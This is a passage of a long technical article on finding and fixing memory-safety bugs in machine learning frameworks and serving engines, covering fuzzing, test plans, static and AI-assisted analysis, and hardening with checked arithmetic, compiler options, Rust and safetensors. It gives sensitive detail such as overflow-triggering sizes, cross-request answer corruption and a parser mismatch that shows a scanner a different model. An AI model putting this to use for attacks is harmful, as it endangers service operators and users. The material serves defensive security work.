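GRIEF found the SGLang crash in about two minutes. Requests for a base model and two LoRA adapters arrived close together while the cache was under pressure. The scheduler's record of active adapters stopped matching the adapters in memory, and a failed assertion ended the process. SGLang accepted each request when it was sent alone.

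Corrupted cached state is harder to notice. In one test, a model correctly answered 87 to an arithmetic problem when the request ran alone. When a particular second request ran at the same time, the model answered 63 in all ten trials, in fluent and confident prose. Changing the text of the second request did not change the wrong answers, so an attacker could corrupt another user's answer but apparently not control its content.

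### Telling a real fault from numerical noise

A server's answer can change even when the server has no fault. Computers round floating-point results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order may depend on which requests share a batch. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the small difference can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change completely.

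GRIEF tests for this by replaying the suspicious requests with random sampling turned off and asking the server for the logarithm of each token's probability. It then applies a short rule:

1. Find the first position where the original answer and the replay differ. If there is none, dismiss the case.
2. At that position, take both tokens' log-probabilities from the replay and calculate Δ = log P(replay's token) − log P(original token).
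3. If the original token is among the replay's most likely candidates and Δ is below a small threshold, treat the difference as noise. Otherwise, report a fault.

Suppose the replay gives its own token a probability of 0.41 and the original token 0.40. Then Δ is about 0.02, and rounding could easily explain the change. If the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.0001, Δ is about 9.2, and rounding is a very unlikely explanation.

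The rule works only if the replay is free of the fault. If the replay repeats the corruption exactly, the two answers match and GRIEF discards the case. It also discards corruption that only changes the outcome of a near tie. GRIEF can therefore miss real faults, which is a reasonable tradeoff for a tool whose reports developers have to read.

Input validation would not catch most of these failures. A limit on some request option might prevent the slowdown, but the crash and the corrupted answers come from combinations of individually valid requests. The engine has to keep its records consistent under load, and a tester has to send overlapping requests to check that it does.

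### A test plan for one operator

Someone assessing a single operator can learn a lot from a few dozen well-chosen inputs before setting up a fuzzer. TensorFlow's `crop_and_resize` is a good example because it takes several related tensors, an output size and floating-point coordinates. The tests start from a valid call with two 100 × 100 pixel greyscale images, one box to cut from image 0, and a 10 × 10 output. Each test below changes one thing and keeps the rest valid.

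| What to vary | Inputs to try | Acceptable result |
|---|---|---|
| Image number | −1, 0, 1 and 2 | 0 and 1 work; −1 and 2 return an error |
| Empty tensors | no boxes; no images; images of height 0 | no boxes gives an empty output; the others return an error |
| Related shapes | three boxes but two image numbers; a box with three coordinates | an error |
| Number of dimensions | one image without the batch dimension | an error |
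| Invalid output size | 0 and −1 | an error |
| Very large output | 46,340 × 46,340; 46,341 × 46,341 | a correct output or an ordinary out-of-memory error |
| Impossible output | 2,147,483,647 × 2,147,483,647 | an error before any large allocation |
| Box coordinates | exactly 0 and 1; slightly outside; 10³⁰; infinity; NaN | an error or the documented result |

The two very large outputs have 2,147,395,600 and 2,147,488,281 elements, one just below the signed 32-bit limit and the other just above it. Each needs about 8.6 GB at four bytes per element. On a machine with less memory, the operator will probably run out before it reaches the calculation, in which case the run doesn't test it.

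A test should pass only if the operator returns the expected error or the right numbers. Checking only for crashes is not enough, because when asked for an out-of-range image, such as image number 2, the operator might silently return whatever follows the images in memory. A slow, simple version of the operator in Python can supply the right numbers for the valid cases.

The next step is to repeat the tests on several builds and compare the results. If the debug build stops with an assertion and the release build carries on, the developers probably used a debug-only check such as `DCHECK`. If ASan reports an error only in the unoptimised build, the optimiser may have hidden the fault. If the CPU returns an error and the GPU returns an answer, the GPU kernel may lack a check, or the framework's documentation may specify a different result for GPUs. The GPU tests should run under compute-sanitizer,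 and TensorFlow's eager and graph modes both need testing.

Finally, the tester should combine some of the changes, such as an empty list of boxes with a very large output size, because some kernels skip their checks when one argument is empty. llama.cpp's RPC server also skipped its checks in this way.

### Judging whether a crash is more than a crash

On Linux, the signal that ends the process gives a first indication of how serious the bug is. SIGABRT usually means a failed assertion, and SIGFPE usually means an integer division by zero. Either can take a service offline, but neither by itself exposes or changes memory. SIGSEGV means the program used an invalid address, which needs a closer look.

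Christou and colleagues' 135 reproducible crashes included 56 aborts, 20 arithmetic exceptions and 59 segmentation faults. They examined 55 of the segmentation faults with ASan. In 28, the program had used a null pointer, which normally only crashes it. The other 27, about a fifth of all the reproducible crashes, were potentially much worse. They comprised 22 invalid reads and five invalid writes, many at addresses that the input controlled. CVE numbers did not go mainly to these more serious bugs, since 22 of the 39 were assigned to aborts.

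For a new segmentation fault, the ASan report shows whether the program was reading or writing, and at what address. A write is usually more serious. The tester can then change the input slightly and rerun the program. If the address changes too, an attacker may be able to choose it. An address near zero suggests a null pointer, though a null pointer plus a large index can still reach valid memory. A read is more serious if the data ends up in something the client receives.

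The input that a fuzzer saves may show only the bug's mildest effect. Fuzzers like IvySyn try huge indices, which tend to fall outside the program's memory and crash it at once. The same missing check may let a smaller index read another user's data without a crash. Before dismissing a crash as mere denial of service, a tester should try an index just past the end of the tensor, with ASan on.

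## Finding the bugs by reading the code: static analysis and AI review

A fuzzer finds a bug only if one of its inputs reaches the faulty line and causes a visible failure. In tensor code, triggering that failure may take several gigabytes of input, a cluster of GPUs or a brand of chip that the tester doesn't own. *Static analysis*, in which a program examines source code without running it, needs none of these. Its main weakness is false alarms, because it can report faults that no real input could trigger.

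### How STACK finds unstable code

Compilers remove so much useless code that the few safety checks among the deletions would be hard to find in a full list. Wang and colleagues built a checker called STACK to find those checks. They reasoned that if a check is useless only because of some subtle rule of C, the programmer who wrote it probably misunderstood the rule.

STACK tries to simplify each fragment of a program under two sets of rules. Under the real rules of C, it assumes that the program never does anything undefined. Under the rules that programmers tend to assume, integers and pointers wrap around on overflow, and a null pointer is address zero. STACK reports code that it can remove only under the real rules, because code that it can remove under both is ordinary dead code.

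One of its finds was in the database Postgres, whose code for dividing 64-bit integers looked roughly like this:

```c
if (arg2 == 0) return error;
result = arg1 / arg2;
if (arg2 == -1 && arg1 < 0 && result <= 0) return error;
```

The smallest 64-bit integer is −2⁶³ and the largest is 2⁶³ − 1, so dividing −2⁶³ by −1 gives 2⁶³, which is too large by one. The Postgres developers expected the result to wrap around to −2⁶³, and wrote the last line to catch that result.

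- Under the assumed rules, the last line does something. When `arg1` is −2⁶³ and `arg2` is −1, the result is negative and the test is true, so STACK has to keep the line.
- Under the real rules, that division is undefined, so STACK can ignore this pair of values. Any other negative number divided by −1 gives a positive result. The test is then always false, and the line disappears.

Even without optimisation, this line let a single database query crash the server, because the division instruction on 64-bit x86 processors stops the program. The developers had tried the same division in 2006 and decided it was fine, probably because they were using a 32-bit machine. The safe fix is to compare both arguments before dividing. The developers instead tested whether negating `arg1` changed its sign, but negating −2⁶³ is also undefined, so STACK reported the repair too. A machine learning framework's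 integer division operator has to handle the same pair of values.

Between July 2012 and March 2013, Wang and colleagues ran STACK on operating systems, databases, language runtimes and other system software. Developers confirmed and fixed 161 new bugs. In Kerberos, a system for logging in over a network, all 11 reports led to fixes, and an attacker could have exploited one of the bugs remotely. STACK produced 68 reports for Postgres. Its developers promptly fixed nine after the researchers showed how to crash the server. Another 29 concerned checks that two commercial compilers were already deleting, 26 concerned checks that no tested compiler deleted yet, and four were false alarms.

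STACK examines one function at a time, so it can miss facts that depend on the caller. It also doesn't look for uses of uninitialised variables, and it ignores code that comes from macros, which TensorFlow and PyTorch kernels often use for their checks. It found seven of ten known examples from real systems.

A bigger limitation for machine learning software is that STACK can only find checks that exist. If a kernel looks up row 1,000 without checking that the row is in range, the compiler has no check to remove, so STACK reports nothing.

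### Following untrusted values

To find checks that nobody wrote, an analyser can use *taint tracking*, which follows untrusted values through the program:

1. Mark every value that an outsider controls, such as a token number in a request or a dimension in a model file.
2. Mark every value that the program calculates from a marked one.
3. Remove the mark when the program compares the value with suitable bounds.
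4. Report any marked value that the program uses as an index, an allocation size or the length of a copy.

Static analysis should work best on loaders, where a few C++ functions read a number from the file, multiply it and allocate memory. Input to a kernel is much harder to trace, because it passes through Python, the generated bindings and the dispatcher. An analyser that reads only C++ can't determine where a kernel's arguments came from. It will produce far too many warnings if it marks them all as untrusted, and it will miss the bugs if it treats them as safe.

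Step 3 causes the most trouble. The limit of an ordinary C array such as `char name[40]` is in the source code, but a tensor's limits depend on its shape, which is known only when the program runs. An analyser that finds the test `index < num_rows` must also determine that `num_rows` describes the table being indexed and not some other tensor.

*Automatic Static Bug Detection for Machine Learning Libraries* (Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from TensorFlow Lite. A helper function took one dimension from each of two shapes and returned the first, assuming the two dimensions were equal. Only debug builds checked that they were. If the first was 100 and the second was 10, the function returned 100, and a kernel that used this number for both tensors could read past the end of the smaller one. The developers fixed the bug by returning the smaller dimension.

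Infer, an analyser from Facebook, looks for out-of-bounds accesses by working out the range of each index and the size of each buffer. Here both could have almost any value, so the ranges don't show whether the access is safe.

### General analysers on known bugs

The same 2023 study measured how many bugs general-purpose analysers miss. The researchers collected 410 bugs that developers had fixed in TensorFlow, PyTorch, MXNet and Mlpack, and ran five free tools on the code from before each fix. They counted a bug as found if a warning matched the code involved in the fix and described the same problem.

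The five tools found six of the 410 bugs, or about 1.5%. (The abstract's figure of 0.01% is a slip.) Three of the tools, Cppcheck, Infer and Clang's static analyser, found none. The five tools found two of the 86 integer overflows in the dataset. The paper cites an earlier study of ordinary C programs in which such tools detected between 20% and 53% of the bugs.

Even six may be too many. One is a TensorFlow bug in which a thread had too little stack memory, which the developers fixed by making the stack four times larger. Flawfinder, which searches for the names of risky functions, flagged the right line for an unrelated reason. The line uses a function called `StrCat`, and a function of that name can overflow its destination when it joins strings.

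The comparison is a little unfair to the tools, because the frameworks' developers may already have run similar ones and fixed what they found. But the researchers' explanations are convincing. The tools look for C functions on a list of dangerous ones, and these rarely cause bugs in tensor code. The tools also lack information about what a framework's own macros and functions do. In TensorFlow's PNG decoder, for example, a macro made the function return when a check failed, before the line that freed its buffers, so a malformed image leaked memory. To detect this, an analyser would have to account for the macro's early return and recognise that the skipped line frees memory.

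### Newer tools that reason about shapes

Language models can often infer such things from names, comments and documentation. In *Rise From The Ashes*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built PHOENIX, a PyTorch analyser that uses a language model. It starts from 40 earlier PyTorch fixes and 16 CWE weakness types. For each fix or weakness type, the model summarises the pattern and names a function where it might recur, and PHOENIX retrieves that function's code. The model then describes how a tensor's shape, type or other properties pass from one piece of code to the next, across Python, C++ and CUDA. Finally, it checks whether the receiving code relies on anything the earlier code did not guarantee.

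The researchers compared PHOENIX with two ordinary analysers on the same code:

| Tool | Alarms | Real bugs |
|---|---|---|
| PHOENIX | 36 | 31 |
| Bandit, for Python | 172 | 1 |
| Clang's static analyser, for C++ and CUDA | 218 | 0 |

PyTorch's maintainers confirmed 26 of the 31 bugs and merged 20 of the researchers' patches. Three of the repaired bugs show the range:

- **A missing dimension.** `AvgPool3d` averages small blocks of a three-dimensional image. In one memory layout, the CPU code that calculates its gradients left out the depth when working out where each sample starts. With an output of 4 × 8 × 8 and 16 channels, each sample has 4,096 elements, but the code moved forward only 1,024. It therefore read the second sample's gradients from inside the first. Every such read is within the tensor, so ASan would not report it.
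- **A missing pair of brackets.** The function `check_channel` limits which part of a shared memory area a GPU process may use. With 2,048 bytes, four bytes per entry and eight processes, the limit should be 2,048 ÷ (4 × 8) = 64. Without the brackets it is 2,048 ÷ 4 × 8 = 4,096, so the check was present but accepted channels far beyond the end of the area.
- **A late null check.** Code for Apple's GPUs referred to the first message in an error buffer before testing whether the pointer to the buffer was null. The Linux kernel flaw of 2009 had its lines in the same wrong order, and a compiler may delete the test here too. Whether any compiler did so is unknown.

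Some of the 31 bugs concern inefficient algorithms or misleading diagnostic information rather than security. The study can't show how many bugs PHOENIX missed. Two fuzzers that use language models found 20 bugs in the same comparison, and only one was among PHOENIX's 31, so reading the code finds largely different bugs from running it. Retrieving the real code was essential, because without it the model produced 43 alarms, of which only 17 were real.

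Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues (2026), in *KernelArmor*, go further and try to prove GPU kernels safe. In their system, a language model adds comments that state what each memory access needs, such as an index below the length of the array. A verifier then uses logic to try to prove that these conditions always hold. Another program checks that the model changed only the comments.

The researchers tested 740 programs containing 1,370 CUDA kernels. KernelArmor reported potential bugs in 582 programs, proved 84 safe and reached no conclusion on 74. More than half of the 582 were integer overflows, including this one from a pooling kernel:

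```cpp
(int64_t)(b * C + c) * H * W
```

The programmer converted the number to 64 bits only after the first multiplication. If `b` is 65,536 and `C` is 32,768, their product is 2,147,483,648, one more than a signed 32-bit integer can hold. Converting `b` before multiplying prevents this overflow. Someone skimming the code could easily see `int64_t` and assume the line was safe.

The 79% rate is weak evidence about PyTorch's or TensorFlow's own kernels, because 648 of the 740 programs are generated solutions to a benchmark called KernelBench. In a separate set of 28 carefully optimised programs, KernelArmor flagged only three. Its findings are inputs that the verifier worked out, and maintainers have not confirmed them as bugs.

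The proofs also depend on conditions that somebody still has to check, such as the caller passing valid indices to the kernel. But proofs need not make kernels slow. When an AI coding agent had to keep only verified kernels, they ran at 99% of the speed of kernels written without that restriction.

### Whether newer models find more bugs

AI systems were already finding memory errors in other software in 2025. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* recounts how the researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model that May to find a remotely reachable flaw in the Linux kernel. The model produced about 50 useless outputs for every useful one. In a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the finalists' systems detected 86% of the flaws the organisers had planted, up from 37% a year earlier. Researchers are also trying to reduce the cost.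 *Revelio* (2026) uses cheap models for the first stage, scanning C and C++ files for possible memory errors.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and described its ability to find and exploit flaws as a leap. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence on each skill separately. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend on roughly fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure exploitation.

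The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities published in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for its models, so the increase may partly reflect more searching. In curl, a heavily audited data transfer program that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably came more from raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

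Later results show that AI review is useful, but not whether better models or more searching explain its success. PHOENIX found its PyTorch bugs with GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model. In August 2026, the security company Wiz used Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol to find a PHP flaw that let attackers run code on websites without an account, according to a timeline that Willison quotes. Neither case compares an older and a newer model on the same budget, which would be needed to tell the two explanations apart.

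### What machine-written reports cost maintainers

Someone has to check each report, and a wrong one can look convincing. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (2026) reproduces a report to curl's developers about a call to `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits. The report warned of a buffer overflow if the program did not check the length properly, but the program did so three lines above the call. The text was also too short to overflow the buffer, since it encoded 16 random bytes as 24 characters and the buffer had room for 40.

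curl stopped paying rewards for reported vulnerabilities in February 2026, after a flood of worthless reports. Some described functions that did not exist and crashes that never happened. By October the problem had changed. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, who leads the project, described the reports as high in quality but very numerous. Many are duplicates, because several people run the same tools. Others describe a real bug that no attacker could use. Each takes hours or days to assess, and few come with a fix, although the fix is usually quick once the developers have confirmed the bug.

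Low-quality AI bug reports burden large open-source projects most. A Linux Foundation survey covered in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) found that maintainers of these projects now rank burnout as their top concern. People who run AI review tools can do much of the checking themselves. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects.

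llama.cpp has a written rule. The security policy shipped with build 7593 allows people to find vulnerabilities and write reports with AI, but they must disclose how they used it and review the findings thoroughly by hand before submitting them. The policy explains that volunteers maintain the project and asks for at least 90 days to prepare a fix.

The rule is reasonable but hard to enforce, because a maintainer can't tell whether a careful review took place. Since January 2026, llama.cpp has required a working proof of concept, which is a better filter because a maintainer can run it. For a kernel or loader, the proof of concept can be a small malformed input and the sanitizer report it produces. A patch helps too, as PyTorch's 20 merged fixes suggest.

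Duplicates also weaken the case for secrecy. If one person's model can find a flaw, an attacker's model probably can too.

### What to look for first in a kernel or loader

A human reviewer can save time by starting at the line that touches memory and working backwards. This invented kernel looks up rows of the 1,000-row table, with `row_size` a 32-bit integer equal to 64:

```cpp
int n = ids.num_elements();
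int64_t bytes = n * row_size * 4;
float* out = allocate(bytes);
DCHECK(max_value(ids) < num_rows);
for (int i = 0; i < n; ++i)
    copy_row(out + i * row_size, table + ids[i] * row_size);
```

The last line is safe only if every index is between 0 and 999 and `out` has room for every row. The reviewer looks for the code that guarantees each condition.

Only a `DCHECK` validates the indices, and it does nothing in a release build and never tests for negative numbers. The code stores the output size in a 64-bit variable but does the multiplication in 32 bits. A request with 16,777,217 indices needs 4,294,967,552 bytes, but on most processors the result wraps around to 256, which is enough for one row.

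In a loader, the lines to review first are those that allocate memory, copy data or form a pointer from an offset. A check protects an operation only if it is active in the released program, runs before the operation, and tests the same value that the operation uses.

Reviewers should look early at code next to an earlier fix. For example, INCIBE describes an overflow in llama.cpp's GGUF loader that remained after an earlier fix. After finding one missing check, the reviewer should look for the same omission in the rest of the function and in the operator's other versions.

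The last thing to trace is when the program frees each object. Tokarev and Itach found llama.cpp's use of freed memory by writing out the normal sequence of steps for one thread, then comparing two such sequences side by side to find a moment when one thread could free an object that the other was still using. In llama.cpp's Android sample, a lock existed but did not cover that moment. When a dangerous order of steps looked possible, they checked the code to see whether they could produce it, and built a test if they could.

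## Repairing the code and limiting the damage

In the invented kernel from the previous section, the size calculation can overflow, and the only index check disappears from release builds. A few lines of code fix both faults. Better compiler settings, safer languages and file formats, and isolation can limit the harm from undiscovered faults.

### Writing the check

Here is a repaired version of the kernel, in which every size and index is a signed 64-bit integer:

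```cpp
int64_t n = ids.num_elements();
int64_t count, bytes;
if (mul_overflows(n, row_size, &count)) return error;
if (mul_overflows(count, 4, &bytes)) return error;
if (bytes > max_bytes) return error;
for (int64_t i = 0; i < n; ++i)
    if (ids[i] < 0 || ids[i] >= num_rows) return error;
float* out = allocate(bytes);
for (int64_t i = 0; i < n; ++i)
    copy_row(out + i * row_size, table + ids[i] * row_size);
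```

The function `mul_overflows` multiplies two numbers, stores the result and returns true if it didn't fit. PyTorch's c10 library contains functions like this, and GCC and Clang have built-in ones. They involve no undefined behaviour, so the compiler can't discard the overflow check. All the checks come before the allocation, so the code can return early without having to free memory.

The old version allocated 256 bytes for a request with 16,777,217 indices. The new one correctly calculates 4,294,967,552 bytes. This number fits in 64 bits, so neither overflow test rejects the request, and the `max_bytes` limit has to reject it instead. With the limit of 3 GB per request from the earlier example, the kernel returns an error.

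Where no checked function is available, the program has to test before it computes. The test for signed addition in the section on compilers needs a second line, to catch sums below the smallest integer:

```cpp
if (b > 0 && a > INT_MAX - b) return error;
if (b < 0 && a < INT_MIN - b) return error;
```

If the program has already rejected negative values, `b > INT_MAX - a` is enough.

The security company Trail of Bits spent nine engineer-weeks auditing ExecuTorch, which runs PyTorch models on phones and other small devices, and reported 42 findings (Cygan, Vandevanter and Dahlgren, 2026, *PyTorch ExecuTorch Security Assessment*). The most widespread problem was unchecked integer arithmetic in size calculations and bounds checks. For example, one function calculated a tensor's size in bytes by multiplying its number of elements by the element size. For 2⁶² elements of four bytes, the correct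 result is 2⁶⁴, which wraps around to 0. The bounds check therefore passed, and a kernel could go on to write all 2⁶² elements.

That function returned a plain number and had no way to report a failure, so the developers put the check in the loader, which now rejects any tensor whose size would overflow. Another bounds check had its inequality reversed, so it accepted buffers that were too small. A test with one buffer of exactly the right size and another one byte too short would have exposed the mistake.

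Fixing one bug often leaves similar ones elsewhere in the code. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Executorch package* lists integer overflows from 2025 in ExecuTorch's model loading, and the audit later found more. Cygan and colleagues wrote five search rules for the patterns they kept seeing, such as an unchecked sum inside a bounds check, and used them to find 26 more instances. A developer who repairs a check should write a similar rule and run it on the whole codebase.

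### Where to put the check

A program can check a value once, when it enters the program, or in every kernel that uses it. Cygan and colleagues recommend validating each input as soon as the program reads it from the model file. They also recommend that constructors never create invalid objects, and that each function's documentation specify whether callers must supply valid input. Reviewers then have one main place to look, and the program can reject a bad shape before it starts any GPU work.

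Checking inputs at the boundary isn't enough. Python code can bypass those checks by calling PyTorch's bindings directly, and vLLM's speculative decoding produced an invalid token number from valid requests. A check in the kernel covers every caller, but a framework has hundreds of kernels, and developers will forget to add checks to some.

The service should enforce its own limits, such as the longest prompt or the largest upload, at its boundary. The kernel should check whatever its memory accesses depend on, even if that repeats an earlier check, because comparing a few shapes takes almost no time compared with a matrix multiplication. However, checking every element of a large index tensor can take significant time. A developer can avoid repeating that check by defining a type for checked indices that only the checking function can create, and writing the fast kernel to accept only that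 type.

Some values need checking more often than others. In ExecuTorch, a model can contain an instruction to free the tensor in a numbered slot. The slot number is fixed in the file, so ExecuTorch now checks it once, during loading. The contents of the slot can change while the model runs, so each time ExecuTorch carries out the instruction, it checks that the slot holds a tensor.

### Error, clamp or abort

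The program also has to do something with a bad value once a check has caught it.

| Response | Effect on other clients | Effect on memory | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return an error | none | no bad access | anything an outsider can send |
| Clamp or substitute a value | none | no bad access, but the answer may be wrong | preferences, and GPU code that can't return an error |
| Abort the process | they lose the service until it restarts | no further corruption | internal records that are already inconsistent |
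| Check only in debug builds | possible leaks or corruption | unprotected in the released program | catching mistakes during development |

Returning an error is nearly always the right way to handle an invalid request or model file. In three of the ExecuTorch findings, the process aborted because a model file contained some other value where a tensor was required. The developers added functions that try to convert the value to a tensor and return an error if that fails. An error helps only if the caller checks it, so C++ functions like these should carry the `[[nodiscard]]` attribute, which makes the compiler warn when a caller ignores the result.

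An abort is better than carrying on with corrupted memory. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Compiler Options Hardening Guide for C and C++* (2025) describes a crash as preferable to a compromised system. But when a serving engine aborts, every client loses its request and the engine has to reload the model's weights. An attacker who can trigger one abort can usually do it again after each restart, so an assertion should never test anything an outsider can control.

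Clamping is reasonable when a client asks for too much. If a client requests 10,000 alternative answers and the limit is 16, the server can return 16 and report the change. Clamping is a poor response to a bad index, as the JAX example showed, but GPU kernels often have no better option. A kernel that clamps an index can also set a flag in GPU memory, which the CPU can read along with the results before it sends anything to the client.

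### Compiler options and safer libraries

Some compiler options stop the optimiser from removing checks. For released programs, OpenSSF recommends `-fno-strict-overflow`, which gives signed integer and pointer overflow a defined result, and `-fno-delete-null-pointer-checks`, which keeps tests for null pointers. With `-fno-strict-overflow`, the faulty test `a + b < a` from the section on compilers works as its author intended.

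These options don't add missing checks, and a size that wraps around is still too small for its data. They are a fallback for old code, and new code should use checks that are correct without them.

Compilers can also warn about conversions that may change a value. `-Wconversion` would flag `int n = ids.num_elements()` in the original kernel if the function returns a 64-bit number. It would not flag `int64_t bytes = n * row_size * 4`, because the overflow happens in the 32-bit multiplication, and storing the result in a 64-bit variable loses nothing. Cygan and colleagues got hundreds of conversion warnings on ExecuTorch. OpenSSF suggests that existing projects first record the warnings without failing the build, then fix those that affect indices and sizes, and later treat new ones as errors.

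In ordinary C++, reading index 1,000 of a `std::vector` with 1,000 elements is undefined behaviour, because the last valid index is 999. A bounds-checked standard library tests each such access and stops the program if it is out of bounds. Google (2024) described turning on a hardened version of LLVM's standard library, libc++, that does this. The checks uncovered more than 1,000 bugs, and fixing them reduced the rate of segmentation faults across Google's production systems by 30%. The checks also disrupted an exercise in which Google's own staff played the attackers.

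All this slowed Google's services by an average of only 0.3%, according to slides from LLVM (2025). The slowdown was small partly because of profile-guided optimisation, in which the compiler uses measurements of real runs to decide which code to make fastest. Projects that build without such measurements may slow down more. The GNU standard library has a similar setting, `-D_GLIBCXX_ASSERTIONS`.

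These libraries check only their own containers. The lookup kernel calculates an address from a plain pointer, so neither library would detect a request for row 1,000. Developers can add the library's checks to such code by using `std::span`, a standard type that stores a pointer together with a length. A failed check then stops the process, so the kernel still needs to test the row number first and return an error if it is invalid.

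C++ is changing slowly in the same direction. C++20 specified how signed integers are stored but left their overflow undefined. C++26 includes a hardened mode for the standard library, and reading an uninitialised local variable is still an error but no longer undefined behaviour. Neither version makes out-of-bounds access through a plain pointer safe.

Compiler options affect only the code compiled with them. Most companies install PyTorch as a ready-made package and get whatever options its builders chose. To change them, a company has to build PyTorch from source. Even then, options for the CPU compiler generally don't affect NVIDIA GPU code.

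### The cost of defining undefined behaviour

Compiler writers have long defended undefined behaviour because it makes programs faster. Popescu and Lopes measured how much speed whole programs lose without it. LLVM exploits undefined behaviour in 18 ways, and they used a separate option to turn off each one. Six options already existed, and they wrote the other 12. One option makes signed integers wrap around, for example, and another stops the program on an invalid division.

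They compiled 24 programs totalling 7.3 million lines of code, including a video encoder, a database and several compression tools. They ran 129 performance tests on Intel, AMD and ARM processors, then repeated the tests with *link-time optimisation*, in which the compiler optimises across the whole program instead of one source file at a time. Because a program's speed varies between runs, they treated changes of up to 2% in either direction as noise.

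Overall, the programs gained very little from undefined behaviour. On ARM with link-time optimisation, they even ran slightly faster on average without it. Turning off all 18 kinds at once generally cost more than turning off any one of them. The researchers examined some of the largest changes individually:

| What the compiler stopped assuming | Program | Change in speed | Can the loss be recovered? |
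|---|---|---|---|
| An object is correctly aligned in memory | simdjson, which reads JSON | −13% | yes, with link-time optimisation |
| An object is fully readable | simdjson | −13% | yes, with link-time optimisation |
| Pointers to separate objects never meet | espeak, a speech synthesiser | −4.2% | with moderate work on the compiler |
| Pointer arithmetic stays inside its object | jpegxl, an image format | −4% | with moderate work on the compiler |
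| Null pointers are never valid | pbzip2, a compression tool | −3.2% | with moderate work on the compiler |
| Code marked as unreachable never runs | simdjson | −4% | no |
| All data is correctly aligned | sqlite, a database | −3% | no |
| Divisions are always valid | jpegxl | +7% | no loss |

The 7% gain was accidental, because the extra division checks made the program slightly longer and so moved a frequently executed loop to an address where the processor could run it faster. Differences of a few percent can therefore come from the position of code in memory as well as from the optimisation under test.

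The result is more convincing because Lopes, one of the researchers, had expected something else. In *Undefined Behavior Optimizations in C*, an earlier reply to Popescu, Lopes doubted that the gains were negligible and pointed to a loop that ran 39% faster. Both findings can be true, because a program may spend little of its time in such loops, and modern processors can often run a few extra instructions without slowing down.

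The study's results may not hold for machine learning software, because it didn't test GPU code or any large framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. These frameworks spend much of their time in tight loops over arrays, where optimisations based on undefined behaviour help most. The owner of a serving engine could measure the effect on one system by building it with and without those optimisations and comparing tokens per second.

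Second, the researchers left out-of-bounds access undefined. To define it, the compiler would have to attach bounds to every pointer and test them on each access, which they thought would slow programs a great deal. Their results therefore suggest that keeping existing checks slows programs little, but they don't measure the slowdown from adding a bounds check to every access. Google's 0.3% slowdown is better evidence of that effect, though only for standard containers in Google's own services.

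A project that reads untrusted files or requests should enable the two protective options by default. If a benchmark shows a serious slowdown in one kernel, the developers can exempt the file containing that kernel after reviewing its checks by hand.

### Memory-safe languages

A memory-safe language such as Rust or Go checks array accesses automatically. In Rust, an index past the end of an array causes a *panic*, which stops the thread or the program before the access happens. Cygan and colleagues suggest using such a language for the next generation of ExecuTorch, because it would prevent most of the problems they found from corrupting memory. The potential benefit is large, since Microsoft found that memory errors made up 70% of its security defects from 2006 to 2018, a figure OpenSSF cites.

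Three kinds of failure remain in Rust. A panic still ends the request and perhaps the whole service. Rust doesn't detect integer overflow in release builds unless the developers turn that check on, so a calculated size can still be wrong. Trying to allocate a huge but valid amount of memory is just as harmful in Rust as in C++.

The protection also ends where the program calls native code. Python is memory-safe, and nearly all the memory errors described so far were in C++ or GPU code called from Python. A serving engine written in Rust that uses PyTorch's kernels and a C image decoder would have the same problem. When it starts a CUDA kernel, it passes an address and a size, and Rust can't check how the kernel uses them. Rust code can also bypass the language's rules inside blocks marked `unsafe`, which reviewers should read first.

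OpenSSF quotes a rough estimate of $2.4 trillion for rewriting all C and C++ code. That figure is probably too high now that AI systems can port large programs, but somebody still has to check the result. Loaders and request decoders are the best place to start because they are much smaller than the kernels, receive untrusted data directly, and take up little of the running time.

### Safetensors, a simpler file format

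A file format with fewer features needs fewer checks. Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, stores tensors and a little metadata but no code. Each file begins with the size of its header. The header is JSON text that lists each tensor's element type, shape, and start and end positions in the data that follows.

Each tensor must start where the previous one ends, and its number of elements multiplied by the element size must equal its length in the file. If a file declares the example table's 1,000 rows but contains only 900, the current library rejects it.

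Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) found in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* that an earlier version of the library did not compare tensor positions with the actual length of the data. It accepted a file that was too short, then panicked when a program tried to read the missing tensor. It also multiplied dimensions without checking for overflow, which would probably also cause a panic.

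Trail of Bits carried out both audits and found the same kind of arithmetic mistake in each. In ExecuTorch, which is written in C++, an overflow could let an attacker write outside a buffer and perhaps run code. The core safetensors library is written in Rust without any `unsafe` blocks, so the program stopped instead. The auditors rated the library's arithmetic and data handling as "weak" but its memory safety as "strong". None of the ten safetensors findings was of high severity, compared with eight of the 42 for ExecuTorch. ExecuTorch is a much larger program, so comparing the consequences of similar mistakes is fairer than comparing the totals.

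Hugging Face resolved nine of the ten findings. For the tenth, the developers began to reject tensors with no elements but had to undo the change, because PyTorch and other libraries produce such tensors legitimately. An overly strict check can also break a service, so developers should test new checks on a large collection of real files before release.

The audit was also small, taking two person-weeks in March 2023. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* states the result more strongly than the auditors did. The audit is good evidence that loading a safetensors file with the official library won't run hidden code or corrupt memory, but it doesn't cover other software that reads the format.

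Different programs may interpret the same model file differently. If a header contains the same name twice, the official library rejects the file, while Python's built-in JSON reader keeps the second entry and some other readers keep the first. An attacker could use this to show a security scanner one model and the serving engine another. A scanner should therefore use the same library and version as the program that will load the model.

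Converting an old checkpoint to safetensors is also risky. Hugging Face's conversion script loaded the original pickle file normally, which runs any code inside it. The developers responded by adding a warning and a confirmation prompt. It is safer to convert strangers' checkpoints in a sandbox.

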